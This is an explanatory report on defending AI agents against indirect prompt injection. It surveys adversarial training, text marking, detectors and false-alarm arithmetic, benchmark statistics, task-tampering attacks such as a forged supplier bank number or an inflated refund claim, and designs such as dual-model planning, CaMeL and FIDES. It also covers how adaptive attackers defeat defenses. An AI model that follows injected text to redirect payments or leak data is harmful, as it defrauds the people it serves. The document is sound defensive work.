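In a test of the method, 127 paid participants attacked the original GPT-5 Mini and a retrained version, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts on the latter. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer lowered the figure to 7.1%. Retraining made chat answers slightly worse, and their win rate against those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

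The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks mostly shows that the set is no longer hard for the model.

OpenAI trains the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser in a similar way. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for exploits before criminals find them. According to ITPro, the company trains each updated agent against that attacker, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

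### Marking untrusted text

A company that uses a provider's model usually can't retrain it, but it can change how it formats untrusted text for the model. The simplest method is to put delimiters, such as a pair of unusual symbols, around a document and tell the model not to obey any instructions between them.

Microsoft researchers tested this and two stronger methods, together called "spotlighting", in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The two stronger methods change the text itself, instead of only marking its ends, to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. In datamarking, software replaces the spaces between words with a special character. In encoding, it converts the whole document into base64, a standard scheme that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The developer's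 prompt explains the change, and a capable model can still read the document.

Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, more than half of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in a summarising task. Delimiters roughly halved that share, datamarking reduced it to about 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding caused GPT-3.5 Turbo to misread documents, so they recommended it only for the most capable models.

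They advised against delimiters altogether because an attacker who learns the developer's prompt can copy them. For datamarking, they suggested a new random marker for each request, so that an attacker can't reuse one from a leaked prompt.

Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Phone phreaks made free calls by imitating the tones. Chen, Piet and colleagues add that a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the right note. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Spotlighting makes instructions and data easier for a model to tell apart, but both still arrive through the same channel.

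Microsoft added spotlighting to its Prompt Shields service. Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting and hardened system prompts as a preventive layer, alongside separate detection tools.

Later tests were less favourable. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 with markers inserted throughout retrieved text and found only a marginal benefit, even against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence. A plain warning placed after the retrieved text worked much better, limiting one adaptive attack to a 10.8% success rate in the calendar tests, and to 6.2% when combined with the retrained Gemini 2.5. But the warning told the model not to expose private information, which would also obstruct a user who wanted to share some. It would not stop an attack that changes bank details, because that does not expose any information.

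### Detectors, and how they fail

A detector takes a piece of text and returns a verdict or a risk score. The harness can then block the text, remove part of it or alert someone.

The crudest form of screening blocks known phrases. It fails because an attacker can word the same request in many ways, or write it in another language. In the StruQ tests, one attack translated into Chinese or Spanish still worked on undefended models between half and nearly all of the time. A phrase list would also miss the politely worded supplier email. And it catches innocent text, such as the articles about prompt injection that Khodayari and colleagues had to discard.

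A classifier trained on many examples can recognise attacks whose wording is new. Microsoft's Prompt Shields uses one to look for malicious instructions in documents, web pages and emails (Microsoft, 2025). Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's input, including images and hidden text, and changes Claude's behaviour when a classifier finds a likely attack. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic still called a rate of 1% a meaningful risk.

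Classifiers need regular retraining as attacks change, and one that performs well on old attacks can perform badly on new ones. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated optimisation, while developers of defences still tested mainly against hand-written templates.

Some developers skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. This is quick to set up, but the filter has the same weakness as the agent because it also has to read the attacker's words. The attacker can include a false assurance to the filter that the rest of the text is safe, and a model that confuses instructions with data may accept it.

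Shi and colleagues tried a classifier that reduces this exposure. The harness gives it the user's request and the agent's proposed response, but not the untrusted text, and the classifier judges whether the response makes sense for the request. An attacker can no longer address the classifier directly, though some of the attacker's words may survive in the response. But changing a supplier's record is a plausible response to an order to deal with supplier mail, so this classifier could well approve the fraud. Shi and colleagues rated all their classification defences as middling in performance.

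Other detectors monitor the activations of the agent's model (the numbers that pass between its layers) or its attention patterns (how much weight it gives to each part of the input) for signs that the retrieved text has drawn it away from its task. These detectors don't depend on a list of suspicious words, but they require access to the model's internals, which a company that uses a commercial model over the internet normally lacks. Shi and colleagues tested an attention-based detector only on Gemma 2, a small open model, because of the cost.

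### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose one in every 10,000 items an agent reads contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. For every 10,000 items, the detector catches 0.95 injections on average and flags about 100 harmless items, which is about 105 false alarms for every injection caught.

If an accounts assistant reads 1,000 emails a day, the detector would raise ten false alarms daily and catch a hostile email about every ten or eleven days. If the harness blocks flagged emails automatically, it blocks ten genuine messages a day. If it sends them to the finance team, somebody has to check more than a hundred harmless emails for each hostile one, and will probably stop looking closely within a few weeks. For one false alarm per catch, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless email in 10,500.

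The result depends heavily on how common injections are:

| Share of items with an injection | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 105 |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | about 1,300 |

The last row uses the share of archived web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections. The share in a mailbox that fraudsters target could be much closer to that in the first row, so a company needs figures from its own traffic before it buys a detector.

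The example's 1% error rate is not unfairly high. Shi and colleagues set a filter for statistically unusual text to the same rate, which they considered high, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates between 2.06% and 5.15% in benign tests of its own defence.

AgentSentry makes false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless email that triggers one need not be discarded or sent to a person for review. Before the agent takes its next step, the software reruns the decision with a cleaned version of the retrieved text, without carrying out any actions. If the proposed action depends on the suspicious content, the software removes instructions from that content, revises the action and lets the agent continue. Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks in their main tests, and the agents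 completed an average of 76.1% of their tasks while under attack. The reruns take extra time and model calls.

### Passing on only what the task needs

A parser extracts the few items the agent needs from a text and discards everything else, so it doesn't have to decide whether the text is hostile. For example, the accounts assistant may need only an invoice number, an amount and a due date to match an email to an invoice. An instruction elsewhere in the email then never reaches the agent.

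Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) built a general version in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. Before a tool call, a language model describes the data the call should return, including its format and limits. For example, a date must be in a date format, and an age must be a plausible number. After the call, the model extracts the data that fits this description, and the harness passes on only that data.

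Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the full text. For these, Yu and colleagues first give the text to a model and check whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the software either rejects the text or has the model remove the part that triggered the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some tool results contain injections. With both steps, the average attack success rate was below 1%, lower than with any of the four other defences they tested. The agents completed a moderate share of their tasks. However, the tests used only three fixed styles of attack, and none was designed to exploit the parser. The parser is itself a language model that reads the hostile text, so an injection could manipulate it too. Where the format is predictable, ordinary code can extract the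 data without that risk.

Yu and colleagues argue that an injected instruction cannot satisfy strict limits on format and value. This is true of a sentence placed where a date should be, but the fraudulent email contains a real bank account number in the correct format. A parser that collects new bank details for the assistant will pass the number on, because the format cannot show who owns the account. Leaving bank details off the list of fields prevents this, but then someone other than the assistant has to handle those changes.

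### How far to rely on them

The case for these defences is mostly that they take little effort and computing for what they prevent. Marking text takes a few lines of code, and Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained SecAlign on four graphics processors. A customer who rents a hardened model gets the benefit without doing any work, and the agent keeps all its tools. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, contrary to the common view that this sort of training always makes a model worse. Most attackers are also less persistent than research laboratories, so a model that resists known attacks should reduce incidents.

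These defences can cause some loss of function. Guo and colleagues measured a small decline in chat quality, encoding confused a weaker model, and any detector that blocks mail also blocks some genuine messages. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Those that worked on the text were efficient but gave no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks.

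Adversarial training is hard to rely on because, according to Shi and colleagues, its protection against attacks outside the training data can't be quantified. They describe it as necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI, which has invested heavily in adversarial training, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

The two positions conflict only if a company uses a lower attack success rate as a reason to grant more access. A hardened model is a clear improvement for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, since a rare failure wastes a few minutes. For an assistant that can redirect a supplier's payments, the same failure could cost the full value of an invoice, so the company would still need to check the change in a way that does not depend on how the model reads the email.

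## Measuring resistance to repeated attack

Published attack success rates vary enormously with the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports a rate of 2.0% on one benchmark. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports a rate of 90.9% for Opus 5 on another test. Both figures can be right, because the attacker in the second test was much better prepared.

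### What a benchmark counts

Many papers on agent defences use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested their parser. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2024, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as moving money to another account. The software plants an injection where the agent will read it while doing the task. After the run, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The first check is needed because an agent that ignored everything it read would otherwise get a perfect score.

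An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, and the two can differ widely. In July Anthropic reported on an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, which describes the risk from an attacker who gets one try. But the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker who could keep trying succeeded in about a third of them.

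### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test, such as AgentDojo in its normal use, runs a fixed set of attacks. Static tests are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between models, but they only measure resistance to the attacks in the set. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Gemini 2.5 did far worse on adaptive tests than on static ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In the adaptive test, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

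Narisetty and colleagues also cite results from adaptive attacks on SecAlign, the training method. Optimised attacks had succeeded only 1% and 8% of the time in its developers' tests, but attackers who adapted to it succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. A detector based on attention patterns scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of injections on a different set, and all of them after attackers adapted. The same warning applies to checks outside the model, since their developers have also relied mainly on static tests.

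The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A high success rate proves that a defence can fail, but a low one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. There is also no standard attacker that would make results from different laboratories comparable.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

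$$
P_k = 1-(1-p)^k
$$

because the attacker fails overall only by failing every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the formula and the measurements compare as follows:

| Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

Narisetty and colleagues say these measurements come from coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same numbers for a benchmark of "very strong" attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, but doesn't name the setting. It also reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

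The measured curve is flatter than the formula because scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the expected share of $n$ scenarios that give way within $k$ tries is

$$
P_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]
$$

With more than one try, the overall success rate is always lower than the simple formula gives for the average rate, unless every scenario is equally hard. The Opus 4.5 results are close to those of an invented mix in which 37% of scenarios resist every try and each try at the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The overall rate for this mix is 4.7% at one try, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The match doesn't prove that any real scenario is unbreakable, since one that gave way once in 10,000 tries would look the same after a hundred.

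The curve still rises because a model's output is partly random, so a text that fails on one run may work on the next. The attacker can also change the text between attempts, and needs only one success. In the July coding test, the success rate was 0.56% per attempt. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 67% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The attacker broke 33%, which is half the predicted figure but about 60 times the single-attempt rate.

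Outside a test, few attackers could send one company 200 hostile emails unnoticed, but Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attacker should expect about one success. The attempts are not independent, because many of the inboxes will use the same model, and an email that works against one copy will probably work against others. Defenders should therefore expect long periods without losses and an occasional day when many customers of one provider lose money.

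### Figures from the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan built with developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking. Its attacks are those from public competitions that worked on many models. The benchmark is static, so "15 tries" here means 15 tries with attacks from a fixed collection.

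The table gives the main results from the July and September cards for Claude and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Safeguards" means extra protections added around the model to defend against injection.

| Model | Setting | Tries per scenario | Safeguards | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | Off | in 11 scenarios |
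| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | On | in none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | Off | in 10 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | On | in none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | On | in 36 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

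Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra faced nearly the same attacks (1,804 and 1,810), so their scores of 1.0% and 8.5% are roughly comparable. The difference in safeguards should have favoured OpenAI's model. In the September card, Anthropic also publishes scores for some of its competitors' models. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among these at 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

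A rate from a fixed benchmark can go out of date within two months. Scores got worse when Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios between the July and September versions of the benchmark. The 15-try rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 reached 6.5%, up from the 2.8% listed in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Claude set-up also changed slightly between versions, but the rise across two developers suggests that the new material was harder.

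OpenAI also tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The share of indirect attacks that the models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. These figures are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the GPT-5.6 figures do not give the probability of a breach in real use. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would still give an attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

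Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

### How settings and surfaces change the result

A model that resists attack in one setting may not do so in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later system cards. If the February test also had 14 scenarios, each accounted for about seven percentage points, so these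 rates are rough estimates.

Attacks on Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan benchmark also succeeded most often in computer use, at 4.1% within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. But in September Anthropic also published results from a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated coding attacker, and coding was by far the weaker setting in those results. Without safeguards, 56.9% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 90.9% against Opus 5. Safeguards that inspect tool results cut these rates to 12.8% and 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

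Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up in such detail, and repeated failures may reveal the attack. The 90.9% figure is therefore a poor forecast for an ordinary coding agent, but it shows that the low rates from the fixed benchmark depend on which attacks it includes.

Small differences in configuration can matter too. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled as having the model's "thinking" (reasoning it writes out before acting) switched off had left it on. In the July card, 0.39% of computer-use attack attempts on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%. Other changes to the test may explain part of the difference, but a customer who had switched thinking off to save money would have relied on a figure about a ninth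 of the corrected one.

### What zero out of 129 can rule out

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. If the true success rate per scenario were $r$, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios would be $(1-r)^{129}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 2.3%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate from zero to about 2.3%. For Fable 5.1, with no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, the upper limit is about 2.7%.

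The ten attempts at each scenario share a page and a task, so they give less information than ten separate scenarios would. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a limit of about 0.2%, which is too low.

The calculation accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It assumes that the test scenarios resemble those the agent will meet, but Anthropic chose them by hand. According to the September card, the browser attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer ones. An attack tuned to the current product might succeed more often. However, Anthropic selected scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, which makes the test harsher than ordinary browsing.

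### Attacks that tamper with the task

Most benchmarks test whether planted text can divert the agent to a different task. The fraudulent supplier's email doesn't need to do that, because updating supplier records is already part of the accounts assistant's job. The attacker only needs the update to contain the wrong number. In November, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built a benchmark for such attacks, which they call task tampering (*Beyond Instruction Override*, 2026).

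It has 90 cases, in which an agent works as a company's internal assistant, maintains a software repository or settles disputes in an online marketplace. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer claims in the submitted evidence that the correct amount is $1,074.99. The attacker wins if the agent, while doing the job the user gave it, pays the higher sum.

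Zhang and colleagues define such text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it reads like a command. They wrote up to six kinds of attack for each case. Some state a goal outright, while others mislead the agent about the rules, the available actions, the consequences, the meaning of a figure or the current situation.

A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks that state a goal to 2.4%. Attacks that misrepresented the meaning of a figure still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misrepresented the current state 12.1%. A defence that applies a policy to tool calls barely helped. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with it and 17.0% with no defence. The agent was calling the right tool, and only a value in the call was wrong.

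The five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are older than those in the system cards, so current models may resist better. The gap between kinds of attack matters more than the absolute rates, because it means a defence can do well on a conventional benchmark and still miss much of this fraud. The definition also requires the operator to specify which source has authority over an account number, because otherwise the agent cannot recognise that a supplier's email has none.

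### When the failure rates of two layers multiply

Auto mode has two layers. Probes inspect the results that tools return, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. In both cards, Anthropic writes that an attack would have to defeat the two independently. Suppose that the probes miss 5% of attacks and the classifier also misses 5%. Multiplying the two suggests that only 0.25% get through. The general rule, however, is

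$$
P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{probes miss})\times P(\text{classifier misses}\mid\text{probes missed})
$$

The last term is the classifier's miss rate among attacks that passed the probes. It equals 5% only if the layers fail independently. If every attack that passes the probes also passes the classifier, the last term is 100% and 5% of all attacks get through, which is twenty times the 0.25% found by multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates.

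The cards don't report how often each layer of auto mode fails alone, but results from the stronger coding attacker allow a rough check of whether the probes and the model fail independently. If they did, the probes should stop about the same share of otherwise successful attacks on every model. With thinking on, the probes cut successful attacks by 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Claude Sonnet 5. Without probes, Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the tested models to attack successfully, so the attacks that succeeded against it may also have been better at evading the probes. The probes may also work differently on different models, so this is only suggestive evidence that the failures are related.

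Placing one layer on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions should reduce the overlap, since each checks different evidence. Some overlap can remain with task tampering. Both layers could miss the fraudulent supplier's email because neither has information about who is entitled to change the account number.

Layers of defence can work against each other. Fable 5.1 has a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking, and when it triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the stronger coding test this happened for about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the requests that trigger the classifier may be more dangerous. Still, the classifier sent most requests to a model that was easier to manipulate, and Anthropic says it is working on how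 its classifiers interact.

### Nearly solved, or never solved

The Decoder took the July browser results as a sign that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents, though it noted that the zero success rate applies only with auto mode. Newer models do resist attacks better. Without safeguards, 31.5% of browser attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI cut the success rate for attackers given 15 tries from 27.0% to 8.5% in one model generation.

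The NCSC and OpenAI both say that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The NCSC argues that models have no boundary between instructions and data. A model could lack that boundary and still resist nearly all the attacks anyone has tried, so a falling attack success rate doesn't refute the NCSC's argument.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader doubted that the paper cited for the general claim proves it, and wrote that alternative architectures seem possible. The objection to "impossible" is fair, but alternative architectures would not protect companies that use today's models.

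The evidence fits the middle position best. In one system card's coding tests, a better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9% of attempts, whereas it should have made little difference if the problem were nearly solved. Browser agents with auto mode may be better protected, but the public tests have not yet tried that kind of attacker against them.

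## Separating the plan from untrusted data

A better-prepared attacker can undo much of the protection that training and detectors provide. Other designers therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and they use ordinary software around it to prevent the text an agent reads from determining what the agent does.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tool calls and stores the results. To summarise an email, the three work as follows:

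1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

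The privileged model never receives the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden in either cannot reach a model with tools. Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model's answer may pass to the privileged model if software first verifies that it is harmless, for example by checking that it is on a fixed list of categories.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request, because the privileged model treats whatever the user types as trusted input.

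### Six patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, including the dual-model pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it relies on current language models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

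| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
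| Dual model | A model without tools reads the data, and the planning model handles only variable names | Distort what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Change values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step taken before the deletion |

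Map-reduce suits a request to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that the model wrongly classifies as an invoice, but could get the same result by sending an actual invoice.

Plan-then-execute leaves more room for an attacker. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who hides text in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient but can change the body of the message. If the plan is instead to reply to the attacker's own email, controlling the body may be enough to leak confidential information.

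### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern has a similar gap, which Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 when it published a successor called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's email address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. Text planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the document to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan is unchanged.

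CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a small program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires reading text, the program calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
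3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. For example, the policy may let an email go to a known address but require the user's approval for an address found in a document.

The quarantined model's task is easier, so the model can be smaller and cheaper. It could even run on the user's computer, and then the company that hosts the privileged model would never see the user's documents.

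### A forged account number in a fixed plan

Suppose the finance team asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoices due this week. The privileged model writes a program that reads the invoices, looks up each supplier's account in the ledger and schedules the payments. The program has no step that edits supplier records, and the fraudulent email cannot add one.

Now suppose that the team asks the assistant to process a supplier's change of details. The program might look like this:

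```
email = get_latest_email(supplier)
account = quarantined_model("Find the new account number", email)
update_supplier(supplier, bank_account=account)
```

The fraudulent email doesn't change this plan. The forged number arrives as an ordinary value, in the right format, at a step the user requested, so an agent protected only by a fixed plan would write it into the ledger. The task-tampering attacks that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested work the same way.

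The source tag can stop the fraud. The program derived `account` from `email`, so the account number is tagged as coming from outside the company. If the policy on `update_supplier` allows bank details only from finance staff, the interpreter blocks the call.

A looser policy might accept bank details sent from the supplier's email address. That would stop a stranger, but not a fraudster who has hijacked the supplier's mailbox, because the tag identifies the mailbox and not the person using it. Somebody still has to telephone the supplier, and the strict policy prevents the assistant from skipping that step.

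A vague request gives an attacker more influence. If the team only asks the assistant to deal with the morning's supplier mail, the privileged model has to write a branch in advance for each kind of email that might arrive. The untrusted text of an email then affects which branch runs, but it cannot add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this influence branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

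### The integrity rule

The restriction on untrusted sources follows a much older idea. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to Biba's integrity model, a classic scheme for preventing improper changes to data. In a simple version, every agent, piece of data and action has a trust level, and a higher number means more trust. When an agent reads something, its level becomes

$$
\text{level}_{\text{agent}} \leftarrow \min(\text{level}_{\text{agent}},\ \text{level}_{\text{data}})
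$$

and it may take an action only if

$$
\text{level}_{\text{agent}} \ge \text{level}_{\text{action}}
$$

The first formula records that the agent may have come under someone else's influence. The second prevents that influence from reaching an important action.

For the accounts assistant, a company might assign level 2 to requests from its finance team, level 1 to mail from authenticated suppliers and level 0 to everything else. Editing bank details requires level 2, and telling a supplier when a payment is due requires level 1. The assistant starts at level 2. After it reads a supplier's email, its level is min(2, 1) = 1, so it can tell the supplier when the payment is due but cannot edit bank details. If it then opens a message from a stranger, it drops to level 0 and can do neither. Reading a trusted document afterwards does not raise the level, because min(0, 2) = 0.

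This is a precise form of the NCSC post's rule about dropping a model's privileges to match the source of its input. It ignores the email's wording, so it treats a polite request the same as a crude one. But it is very restrictive, because one message from a stranger disables most of the assistant's functions until it starts a new session or a trusted person authorises the action.

Using two models avoids much of this drawback. The planning model never reads the email, so it stays at level 2, and only the variable holding the email gets the low level. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as implementations of the dual-model pattern that keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

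### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced, puts two information-flow labels on each piece of data. (An information-flow label is a tag that stays with data as the agent uses it.) The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then $z$ is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read the result:

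$$
\text{readers}(z)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)
$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales figures, and one from Marco, who is not yet authorised to see them, asks about sales. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so once the agent has read both, only Alex may read its draft. The software therefore won't send the draft to Marco without Alex's approval.

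FIDES checks two policies before a tool call:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if its label is trusted.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient may read that data.

An operator can require a call to satisfy both policies or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second policy alone does not prevent an injection from triggering a call, but it limits what the call can disclose. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same labels to a command-line shell for agents, explains that accepting either policy lets the agent send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only if untrusted text did not influence the decision. This lets users share a confidential file on purpose but stops a hostile email from making the agent share it.

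FIDES also makes the dual-model pattern less restrictive. It hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the context less trusted or more confidential. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might see timestamps generated by the mail system while every subject line and body stays in a variable. Policies can also set different rules for each argument of a call, so a message to a colleague can include text from the web if a trusted source chose the recipient.

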